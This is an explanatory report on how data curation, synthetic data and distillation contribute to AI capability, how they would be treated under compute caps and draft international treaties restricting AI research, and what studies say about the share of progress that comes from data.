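# Data curation, synthetic data and distillation as capability-advancing AI research

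## Data work, distillation and the idea of capability-advancing research

Capability-advancing research is research whose results let AI systems do more, or do the same with less computation. The category matters mainly to proposals for halting or capping the development of the most powerful AI models. These proposals usually limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model. Developers can still research better methods under such a limit, and those methods let them get more out of the permitted computation. Some proposals therefore restrict research as well, which requires defining which research counts as capability-advancing.

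A new training algorithm clearly counts as capability-advancing research, but work on training data is harder to classify. This work includes choosing which web pages a model learns from, having one model write exercises for another, and training a small model to imitate a large one. It can improve a model a great deal, but much of it resembles the routine work of archivists, statisticians and hospital data managers, and it is not obvious how a restriction could cover it without also covering theirs.

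### Why a limit on compute leaves a gap

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Regulators are interested in compute because large runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development based on training compute. European law already uses this measure. The European Commission considers a model "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or images.

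A limit on training compute becomes less effective as methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues argue that capability depends on both compute and algorithms, so it can keep growing through one when the other is limited. They use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would match what a run of 10^24 achieves today. Eventually consumer computers would be enough, and nobody could monitor those adequately. They therefore propose restricting research as well, which they concede is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

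The threefold figure is uncertain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter piece from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anson Ho guesses tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The argument holds even at the bottom of that range, since at twofold a year a hundredfold gap closes in under seven years. A better objection is that all these estimates come from years when compute was growing fast. Ho thinks that much of the measured progress may come from a few inventions that help more at larger scale. If so, a cap would slow progress in methods as well as growth in compute, and the gap would change more slowly than the arithmetic suggests. Ho's other explanation is better data, and a cap would not obviously stop people from improving data.

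### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Few developers describe the whole training process. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step.

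They began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, containing 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules for removing spam, adult sites, pages full of symbols and anything not in English cut that to 38.8 billion. Deleting exact copies left 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies and repeated boilerplate left 9.7 billion. The team then ran two small classifiers on what remained, one to sort pages into 24 topics and one to score their quality. These steps are data curation, which means selecting, cleaning, deduplicating and weighting data that already exists.

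Weighting the data requires experiments. A data mixture is the set of proportions in which sources such as web text, code and academic papers enter training. To find a good one, the team trained and tested many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture. They fitted a statistical formula that predicts test results from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted results. For web text, the resulting mixture was weighted heavily towards science, mathematics and software. The team also repeated the highest-quality pages up to seven times and dropped the worst.

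The next and longest stage is pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters to predict this text. The larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, processed 5.5 trillion tokens in about 45 days on up to 1,024 chips.

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that draws on an earlier Olmo model, defines it as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture, with ever smaller adjustments to the parameters, to improve skills such as mathematics. For Olmo 3, the mixture was 100 billion tokens, and by the team's own labels about 57 per cent of it was synthetic, meaning that a model or program produced it. For one synthetic dataset, the team started with the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a public mathematics test. For each problem, the team generated 100 similar ones, wrote solutions as short computer programs, and added conversational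 discussions of those solutions.

The midtraining mixture also contained worked reasoning from other developers' models, including Google's Gemini. Training on such material is called distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). In the original technique, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the wider use of the word inaccurate, but it is now common, and both versions transfer ability from teacher to student. Distillation overlaps with synthetic data, since a solution written by a stronger model is synthetic data and training on it is distillation. Synthetic data can also be made without a teacher, for example by a script that generates arithmetic exercises.

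The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on the team's combined mathematics score during midtraining. That is a large jump for 100 billion tokens on top of 5.9 trillion, or under 2 per cent more data. But it overstates the gain in general ability, because some of the new material imitates the kind of problem in the tests, and the shrinking adjustments made to the model during this stage probably raise scores whatever the data.

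Post-training turns the result into a usable assistant or reasoner. The Olmo team first trained the model on worked answers, many of them synthetic, then on pairs of better and worse answers. The third step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for success. For mathematical and coding problems, a verifier, such as a set of code tests, checks whether an answer is correct. On the 2025 papers of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the larger model scored 66.2 per cent after the first step, 70.7 after the second and 78.1 after an extended version of the third. Every step involves data work, whether choosing problems, writing solutions or pairing answers.

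### Counting the compute

A standard approximation gives the compute of a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, a parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameter, for a total of about six. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a European Commission example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. The Commission gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for this model, and the formula gives the same figure. For the pretraining of the larger Olmo 3, the formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, just over the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

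The formula has no term for data quality, so a training run on 5.5 trillion tokens of spam takes as much compute as a run on the same number of tokens from textbooks.

The research that separates the two also needs little compute. Each of the tiny models in the mixture experiments was trained on 3 billion tokens, which takes about 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP. The team's rule of thumb was five trial models per category, so 24 web topics would take 120 trials and about 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the main run. The team also tested the whole midtraining stage several times on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, using at most about 4 × 10^21 FLOP each time. Scher and colleagues would not monitor single runs below 10^22 FLOP. An inspector who watched only for large runs would therefore miss most of the work that made Olmo 3's data good.

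### What a dataset is worth

Researchers need a common unit to compare the benefits of better data and more training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match an improvement. The paper applied it to enhancements added after training, but it also works for data. Suppose a model trained on ordinary web text needs 4 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a score of 60, while the same model trained on a cleaner dataset needs only 10^23 FLOP. The cleaner dataset has a compute-equivalent gain of 4.

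The paper's procedure starts from a fixed amount of compute, C:

1. Train a model with compute C without the improvement and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and the improvement, and measure the higher performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would reach this higher performance without the improvement.

The gain is C′ divided by C. Researchers call the product of this gain and the compute actually spent "effective compute". A developer who uses all of a 10^24 FLOP cap, with a dataset that gives a gain of 4, has the same effective compute as one who spends 4 × 10^24 FLOP on the old data.

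The third step is difficult because it involves a model that usually nobody has trained. Often researchers can get only a lower bound, from a case in which a small model with the improvement beats a larger one without it. The factor also depends on the test, since training on a dataset full of mathematics will help most on a mathematics exam, and it can change with scale. Epoch AI uses experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, to compare the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A single number for "the value of this research" therefore applies only to one test at one size of run.

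The efficiency gain from distillation also depends on whether the teacher's training compute is counted. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. For a developer who already has the teacher, that cuts training compute more than 30-fold. A developer who has to train the teacher first uses 103 per cent of the teacher's compute in total, and so saves none.

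### Three effects of one improvement

The frontier is the highest general capability that any model has reached. Diffusion is the spread of existing capability to more actors, smaller models or cheaper hardware. The same improvement can advance the frontier and speed up diffusion.

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the dataset that reduces compute needs by a factor of 4 can have three effects. A leading developer already training at the cap can use it to build a better model than anyone has built before, which raises the frontier. Another developer, content with the old level of capability, can reach it using a quarter of the compute. A university group limited to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP can now train a model that used to require the full 10^24, which brings the capability to a new actor.

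Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of a better method. The performance effect is the improvement in performance at a fixed compute budget. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less to reach, so more actors can reach it. They give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because hardware became cheaper.

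For a rule about research, it helps to separate the access effect into lower cost and wider spread, because one can occur without the other. A company can lower its own costs with an efficient dataset that it keeps secret, which does not help anyone else. Publishing a model's parameters gives the capability to everyone who can run the model, but does not make training cheaper. Much of the current spread of capability happens through this kind of publication. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average.

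Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to stay ahead even as capability spreads, because they benefit from every improvement too and can buy more compute. A binding cap on compute would remove their compute advantage. Developers at the cap could then stay ahead only through research on better methods and data, which a compute limit does not cover.

Distillation seems to spread existing capabilities more than it advances the frontier. Epoch AI considers how a laboratory with a tenth of its rivals' compute might compete, and concludes that only new algorithms and better data could take it past the frontier, while copying rivals' inventions or training on their models' outputs mainly helps it catch up. Epoch AI adds that catching up makes it easier to overtake rivals later, so the line between spreading and advancing capabilities is not entirely clean.

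### Why data work is hard to place

A restriction that named techniques would also cover ordinary work outside AI research. Listing deduplication would cover a hospital's search for duplicate patient records, and listing source weighting would cover standard practice in survey statistics. Several steps in the Olmo 3 pipeline would be useful even if no language model were involved. The team converted academic PDFs into clean text, which any digital library might want, and removed documents with sensitive personal information, which protects people's privacy. They also used distillation to turn a slow topic classifier into a fast one that could sort billions of web pages, but the resulting model can only assign pages to 24 categories.

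A restriction could instead be based on effects and cover any work that lets general models do more with the same compute. This fits how researchers measure progress, since Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improvements in data quality alongside algorithms and training techniques. But the effect of a dataset is often unknown until someone trains a model on it. The Olmo team tested 25 sources of mathematical data in 80 short training runs and kept five.

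The remaining way to decide what to exempt is by purpose. Scher and colleagues want to spare narrow applications such as self-driving cars, and PPC Land reports that the European Commission's guidelines exclude models for narrow tasks even if their compute exceeds the threshold. An official can test a finished model to see whether it is narrow. But a method for filtering text, or a collection of chemistry papers that a university group assembled for its own field, is not tied to one purpose, and a developer of general models can use it as soon as it is published.

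## A draft treaty that names data curation and data generation

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement as an example for governments to negotiate and rewrite. It has fifteen articles, most of them with a commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a Coalition Technical Body would write and apply the technical rules. The purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

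Paragraph 19 of Article II defines "methods used to create frontier models" with a list of examples: model architectures, optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters), ways of splitting text into tokens, "data curation, data generation", ways of dividing work among chips, and training algorithms. The list is open-ended and includes post-training, but it excludes methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as better prompts.

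This definition puts filtering web pages and writing synthetic exercises in the same class as inventing a new architecture. But a treaty definition has legal effect only through the articles that use it, so the status of data work depends on the limits on training in Article IV and on research in Article VIII.

A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *Article II* of the treaty has the same definition, which includes data curation and data generation. The two drafts share much of their wording but treat research differently.

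### Limits on training

Article IV divides training runs into three tiers by compute. A developer needs no permission for a run below the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach that threshold. Every run between it and the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP needs approval, and nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP.

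The Strict Post-training Threshold of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of an existing model. It is aimed at the 50 to 100 models that developers had trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so it is too late to stop people using them, but according to the proposal, states could still prevent large modifications.

Midtraining would probably count as post-training under the draft treaty, because it follows the initial training and focuses on particular skills. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the standard formula gives about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP for this stage, so it would need approval but would be well below the prohibited level. Midtraining the smaller model would not need approval.

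A developer seeking approval must hand over the training code and give the Technical Body's staff supervised access to all the training data. The staff may examine the data at the facility or through a secure system, under rules against copying it, and the Technical Body can refuse the run if its staff do not get enough access. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing. The commentary suggests reviewers might look for data meant to teach a dangerous task, such as automating AI research.

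The inspectors also check the training code against the AI Technique Whitelist, a list of approved methods that the Technical Body maintains. An unfamiliar method in the code would suggest restricted research. The check is less useful for data. Filtering happens before training starts, so the filter need not appear in the training code, and reviewers would see only the pages it kept. The Technical Body may ask for further documents, which could include the filter. It could also put filtering methods on the Whitelist, since a monitored run may "only employ techniques on this Whitelist". But it is unclear whether a run "employs" a filter used on its data months earlier.

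*Article IV* of the website draft has the same numerical limits and rules on access to data, but no Whitelist. It also treats 30 days without a reply as approval, unless the international authority gives notice that it needs more time.

### Two wordings of the research restriction

Article VIII of the website draft restricts any improvement, however small, to the "methods used to create frontier models" that would raise capability or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It uses Article II's definition of that phrase, which names data curation and data generation, so the restriction covers both.

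The version by Scher and colleagues is narrower. It covers improvements to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" that would "significantly" increase capability toward superintelligent performance, or would "dramatically" reduce the compute needed to develop such systems. It exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, as long as that research does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

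| | Website draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Methods covered | Those in Article II, including data curation and data generation | "Methods for training general-purpose AI systems", with no definition |
| Size of improvement | Any | "Significantly" more capability or "dramatically" less compute |
| Research on specific applications | No exemption in the research article | Exempt unless it advances general capabilities |
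| Whitelist for monitored training | No | Yes |

The phrase that Article II(19) defines does not appear in the second version of Article VIII or anywhere else in that agreement outside its definition, so the definition has no effect. It may be left over from the wording on the website. Lawyers could also argue about whether data work is a method for "training" at all.

Data work may fall outside the ban because the drafters had a defined phrase available and used a different one, because people prepare data before training begins, and because the commentary on Article VIII discusses algorithms. But the same commentary says the ban should cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. Scher and colleagues elsewhere credit improvements in "algorithms and data" for the rising capability of models at a given level of compute. The Vienna Convention on the Law of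 Treaties (1969) also requires a reader to consider a treaty's context and purpose as well as its ordinary meaning, which favours including data work. That is probably the better reading, but a treaty backed by criminal penalties should not depend on inference, and a reference to Article II(19) would remove the doubt.

### One filter under both wordings

Suppose a university team builds a classifier that picks good web pages for training more accurately than existing classifiers do. The team trains small models on the selected pages and finds that they reach a given test score with less compute than before.

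This is restricted research under the website draft, because a quality filter is data curation and this one makes AI development more efficient. It would still be restricted if the filter saved only 2 per cent of compute, or if the team had built it for a medical model. The team's best argument would be that the article's opening gives its purpose as preventing research that "advances the frontier of AI capabilities", and that a small saving does not do that.

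If a filter counts as a training method, whether Scher and colleagues' wording restricts research on it depends on how much the filter helps. They give no number for "dramatically", but their discussion offers some guidance. They call a threefold yearly fall in required compute a "fast grind" and give the transformer, which they credit with a 7.2-fold reduction, as an example of much faster progress. Research on a filter would surely be restricted if its compute-equivalent gain were 7, and surely not if it were 1.2.

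But small gains multiply. If six teams each find an independent improvement worth a factor of 1.2, the combined gain is almost 3, a full year of progress at the paper's rate. None of the teams would have done anything restricted unless officials judged the improvements together. The website wording avoids this problem but covers a great many trivial results.

The exemption for applications could also cover research that ends in a restricted result. A filter that selects radiology reports for a diagnostic model would be exempt, but if the team then discovered that the same technique also selects good general text, the research would no longer clearly qualify. The team might not foresee this, because a filter's value emerges only in training. Article IX partly addresses the problem by requiring each state to set up a secure way to report and contain "inadvertent discoveries".

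The team's experiments would use models small enough to need no approval under Article IV, but they could still be part of a research project banned under Article VIII, which has no minimum compute threshold.

### Compute spent on making data

Both drafts define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. Running a finished model, which researchers call inference, does not change its parameters. Using an existing model to write exercises or a classifier to score billions of pages is inference, so neither appears to count towards the thresholds, although training the classifier would.

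At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. That is twenty times the Monitored Threshold, and none of it would count. The developer could then use the full 10^24 FLOP to train a new model on the result. A developer could also generate ten answers to every problem and keep only the best, which multiplies the compute used to produce the data without changing the compute used for training.

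Monitoring chips under Article VII would not easily prevent this. States want to keep running existing AI services, so the agreement permits inference. One proposed technique is to connect chips with slow cables, which would make training impractical but leave inference possible. Chips limited in this way could still generate training data.

Scher and colleagues accept that checking what an existing model is doing is much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one, and that controls on inference would be more invasive. As of August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through inference. Their example of dangerous inference is a model doing AI research. Writing training data is less demanding than AI research, and models were already doing it on a large scale in 2025, as the synthetic part of Olmo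 3's midtraining mixture shows.

Article VIII restricts work that improves methods, so it also doesn't cover a company that uses a published method to produce a hundred times more synthetic data. If that data then goes into a training run above 10^22 FLOP, reviewers will see it under Article IV and can object. Neither article seems to apply to smaller runs.

### Publishing, teaching and moving the boundary

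The Technical Body's Research Controls division would classify each restricted research activity as Controlled or Banned. States would monitor Controlled research and make it available for review. Neither draft gives a test for choosing between the two, so the university's filter could end up in either class.

The difference matters to the team because states may not assist or share Banned research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. A conference could not accept the team's paper, a website could not host the code, and a lecturer could not explain the technique to students. Methods that were already public would presumably remain lawful to teach, since the article concerns improvements, but the text leaves this unclear.

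The Research Controls division could also change the categories. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the Technical Body could impose a change immediately for 30 days. Keeping the change after that would require approval from the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. A filter that was lawful in March could therefore be restricted in April. Researchers can ask for a ruling before they start, but who applies the rules may matter more than whether they say "any" improvement or a "dramatic" one.

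Scher and colleagues compare this role to that of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which decides day to day which nuclear information is secret. The comparison works better for chip design than for data. Officials can often recognise a dangerous nuclear document by its subject, such as the design of a bomb, but a highly valuable text filter can have almost the same code as a useless one.

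A ban on publication also faces a legal difficulty in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even by someone who has never worked for the government. Scher and colleagues say it is unresolved whether this rule is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal district court held in *Bernstein v. United States* (1996), a case about encryption, that source code is speech under the First Amendment. The code for a filter would presumably have the same protection, though a court might give more weight to a threat of extinction than to the government's concerns about encryption.

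### The case for restricting research, and objections to it

The authors want to restrict research partly because required compute falls steadily each year. They also worry about sudden inventions. By the estimate they use, the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and a comparable invention might arrive with too little warning to lower the thresholds in time. Finally, they worry that researchers might find an approach to AI that needs so little compute that counting chips no longer helps. They think much better methods probably exist, since people learn from far less data than current models do.

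Data work contributes mainly to the steady progress, at least when it consists of one slightly better filter after another. The word "dramatically" is better suited to covering sudden inventions. To stop the steady progress as well, the treaty would need either wording closer to the website's, which is broad, or a way to judge improvements cumulatively.

One objection is that such a restriction would damage useful science. Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but concede that the restriction may have to be somewhat broad within AI. Their hope is harder to justify for data work, because libraries, hospitals and statistical offices also do a lot of it. Their exemption for specific applications mostly helps work that stays within one application.

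A related objection concerns state power. Article IX provides for interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment, and placing auditors inside some organisations. *Article IX* of the website draft adds monitoring of researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which they consider a much greater danger to freedom. They also argue that multilateral control, transparency and a narrow scope would limit abuse.

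Whether the scope can be narrow depends on how many people the authorities have to watch. The authors estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential to frontier development, and that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Designing and testing a new architecture at scale probably requires the smaller group. Building a text filter or a set of synthetic exercises takes more common skills, so watching only the leading researchers would miss some of this work, and extending surveillance to everyone capable of it would be very intrusive.

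In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher treats international verification as a key test of any rule, such as whether one country can check that another has decommissioned a data centre. Data research has no comparable physical sign, since a filter can fit on a laptop. The agreement relies instead on intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers, to whom states would offer asylum. It also relies heavily on restricting funding and publication, on the reasoning that most researchers want legal jobs. That seems plausible for university groups and for public datasets, which are valuable largely because people share them, but less so for a company that improves its data in secret.

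### Data work before a full agreement

The authors do not expect states to adopt all of this at once. They describe one possible route in stages, beginning with joint declarations and chip tracking. In the second stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems, excluding algorithms, and would notify each other before major training runs. Negotiations on the training cap and the research restrictions would come only in the third stage, and the measures would take effect in the fourth.

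Developers could keep improving their data during the earlier stages. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at the Strict Threshold more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect. They set the threshold low partly for this reason, and the Technical Body could lower it further. But doing so would affect only future training runs, and states could not recall datasets and filters that researchers had already published.

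## How much AI progress comes from better data

A research ban that left out data work would not cover some AI progress, and how much depends on what data has contributed so far. Few researchers have measured that contribution. Most estimates of progress in AI software combine better data and better algorithms in one number. In September 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author published an experiment that separates the two.

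### Old and new data with old and new models

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses one openly published model recipe and one public text corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe includes the architecture, the optimiser and settings such as how fast the parameters change during training. The recipes run from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from much larger scrapes of the web, filtered by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

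They trained models on pairs of recipes and corpora at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, including all 49 pairs at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. For each budget, they looked for the best balance between model size and the amount of training text.

Patel and Han compared language models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. They didn't use the usual measure, loss, which is how badly a model predicts a sample of text. A model predicts text better when the text resembles its training data, so loss would have favoured whichever corpus was most like the sample. They then used the OLMES scores to calculate the compute-equivalent gain of each newer corpus and recipe.

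At 10^19 FLOP, the efficiency gain was 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from model recipes. Because efficiency gains multiply, they are easier to compare in doublings than by the ratio Patel and Han use, which is 3.24 times more gain from data. Data contributed about 3.6 doublings and model recipes about 1.9, so data accounts for roughly two thirds of the total.

Patel and Han also checked whether the gains from improvements to the recipe and the corpus depend on each other. They modelled the score of each of the 49 pairs as an average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus. This model explained 88 per cent of the variance in scores. The other 12 per cent includes any interaction between recipe and corpus, as well as noise, since they trained each pair only once. They conclude that the gains are mostly independent.

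Their yearly figures fit this conclusion less well. If the gains in compute efficiency were fully independent, the newest recipe on the newest corpus should be about 44 times (12.0 × 3.7) as efficient as the oldest recipe on the oldest corpus. The measured improvement was 1.57-fold a year, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65, or only about 15-fold over six years. Better data alone improved efficiency 1.51-fold a year, almost as much as data and recipe together.

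The share of the gain credited to data therefore depends on which improvement comes first. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 pair, improving the data first gives a 12-fold gain out of the total 15-fold, or about 90 per cent of the doublings. Improving the recipe first leaves about a fourfold gain for data, or just over half of the doublings. Two thirds is a reasonable middle figure, but the experiment does not establish it.

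### What small runs can miss

The largest runs in the experiment used a hundred-thousandth of the compute that Scher and colleagues would allow. Patel and Han think research on models was probably valuable mainly because it made much larger runs possible. Large runs fail in ways that small ones do not, for example when the adjustments to the parameters grow out of control, and many inventions prevent such failures. Little or none of their benefit shows up in an experiment with small models.

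The choice of test also matters. The Pile, a corpus of 22 sources that include medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because code and patents do little to help a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking could easily be different on a programming test. Patel and Han also warn that their results depend on which corpus and recipe represent each year, and that more tuning might change the figures for recipes by more than their error bars suggest.

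Other omissions could make data look less important than it is. Most of the corpora are drawn from the same archive, Common Crawl, so the 12-fold gain mainly reflects better selection and extraction of existing web text. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, text from new sources or answers written by experts. They also left out reinforcement learning, which requires large collections of tasks and which they credit with many of the gains of the last two years.

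The gain from selection may shrink as models grow, because a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) finds that large models trained for long enough do better on unfiltered web text than on filtered versions of it. However, it predicts that a full archive of 240 trillion tokens would overtake one standard filtered version only at about 10^30 FLOP, a million times the proposed cap. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also finds that the best filter gets looser as compute grows, but predicts that at 10^23 FLOP it would still keep only the top 10 per cent of one web collection and the top 30 per cent of another. This objection is therefore weaker under a compute cap than for today's largest runs.

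### Estimates from historical models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took a different approach and trained no new models. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation relating each model's loss to its size, its training data and its date. In simplified form:

loss = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective data)^β

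A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate. Effective data is the actual number of tokens multiplied by a factor that grows each year, and effective parameters are defined the same way. If the factor for data doubles, a newer model learns as much from a billion tokens as an older model did from two billion.

The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a nearly threefold reduction each year, close to the rate Scher and colleagues use in their argument for restricting research.

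Better text would raise the factor for data, but so would an architecture that learned more from the same text. Ho and colleagues write that separating the two "is not a question that our model equips us to answer". They attribute more of the improvement to efficient use of data than to efficient use of parameters. Between an early transformer and Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, data efficiency accounted for 11.3 per cent of the improvement and parameter efficiency for 1.5 per cent, with larger models and datasets accounting for the rest. But in Epoch AI's review of software progress, Anson Ho, who led the study, later called this weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reverse the result.

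The overall rate is also uncertain, because Ho's equation assumes that every developer had equally good software at any given time. According to Ho, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower.

Patel and Han's 1.57-fold rate is much lower than threefold, and they offer several reasons. Some inventions help only in larger runs or with longer texts, and their experiment did not vary how text was split into tokens. Also, they measured test scores, whereas Ho and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia articles and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. Subtracting one rate from the other therefore would not isolate the contribution of data.

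### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind the gains that Ho and colleagues estimated. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the innovations they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 in small models, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

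However, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, and so does the gain from dividing compute differently between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised using most of any extra compute for larger models, but a 2022 paper showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and the new division of compute account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

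Ho and colleagues' rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The experiment does not show that better data accounts for this remainder, because every run used the same web corpus. Gundlach and colleagues list data selection as one possible explanation, alongside better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small inventions and errors in their own extrapolation. Those errors could be large. If the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's rates of improvement were 25 per cent larger or smaller, their total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The unexplained factor would be about 45 at the low end of that range and would disappear at the high end.

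A more basic problem is that both studies measure loss. Training on a corpus of educational pages might make a model better at exam questions but worse at predicting ordinary web pages, which could look like a step backwards when measured by loss. Even a complete explanation of the 22,000-fold figure could therefore miss much of how better data improves capability. The remainder is neither an estimate of data's contribution nor an upper limit on it.

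Hans Gundlach, the study's lead author, does not think that data explains most progress. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), he examines a public contest to train a model the size of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The contest also fixes the data, yet he estimates that efficiency has still improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. He then looks at modern copies of GPT-2. One matched the largest original model on a common-sense test with less than a third of the training tokens. Part of that saving comes from avoiding needless repetition of the same text, so he guesses that better data quality alone contributed a factor of 2 to 4. He finds the data explanation more plausible for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

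### The case that "algorithmic progress" is mostly data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Ho considers Millidge's argument the best one for this view. Millidge points out that developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic data, closely targeted at the tasks they want models to do. They also spend heavily on it. Surge AI, which supplies training data, reportedly had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. Millidge also cites the Phi models, which Microsoft trained largely on synthetic text.

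Developers' spending on data shows that they value it, but not how much compute it saves. Ho finds the evidence from synthetic data and distillation stronger, citing savings such as DistilBERT's. Yet some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very fast progress, so Ho doubts that data can explain all of it.

Ho also doubts the explanation based on scale, because Gundlach and colleagues used experiments at or below 10^18 FLOP to draw conclusions about runs up to 100,000 times larger. In the year before his review, models improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Ho concludes that data and scale both matter, but that existing estimates cannot show how much each contributed.

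Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Better synthetic data could reasonably be counted as an algorithmic advance, because it comes from better procedures for generating and checking text. A program that writes and verifies a million geometry proofs is an algorithm by any ordinary definition, even if its output is a dataset. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of the classifier behind UltraFineWeb. If all such programs counted as algorithms, the share of progress credited to data would fall sharply, even though researchers would be doing the same work. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, instead puts distillation and expert-written data in a separate category of "data-related improvements".

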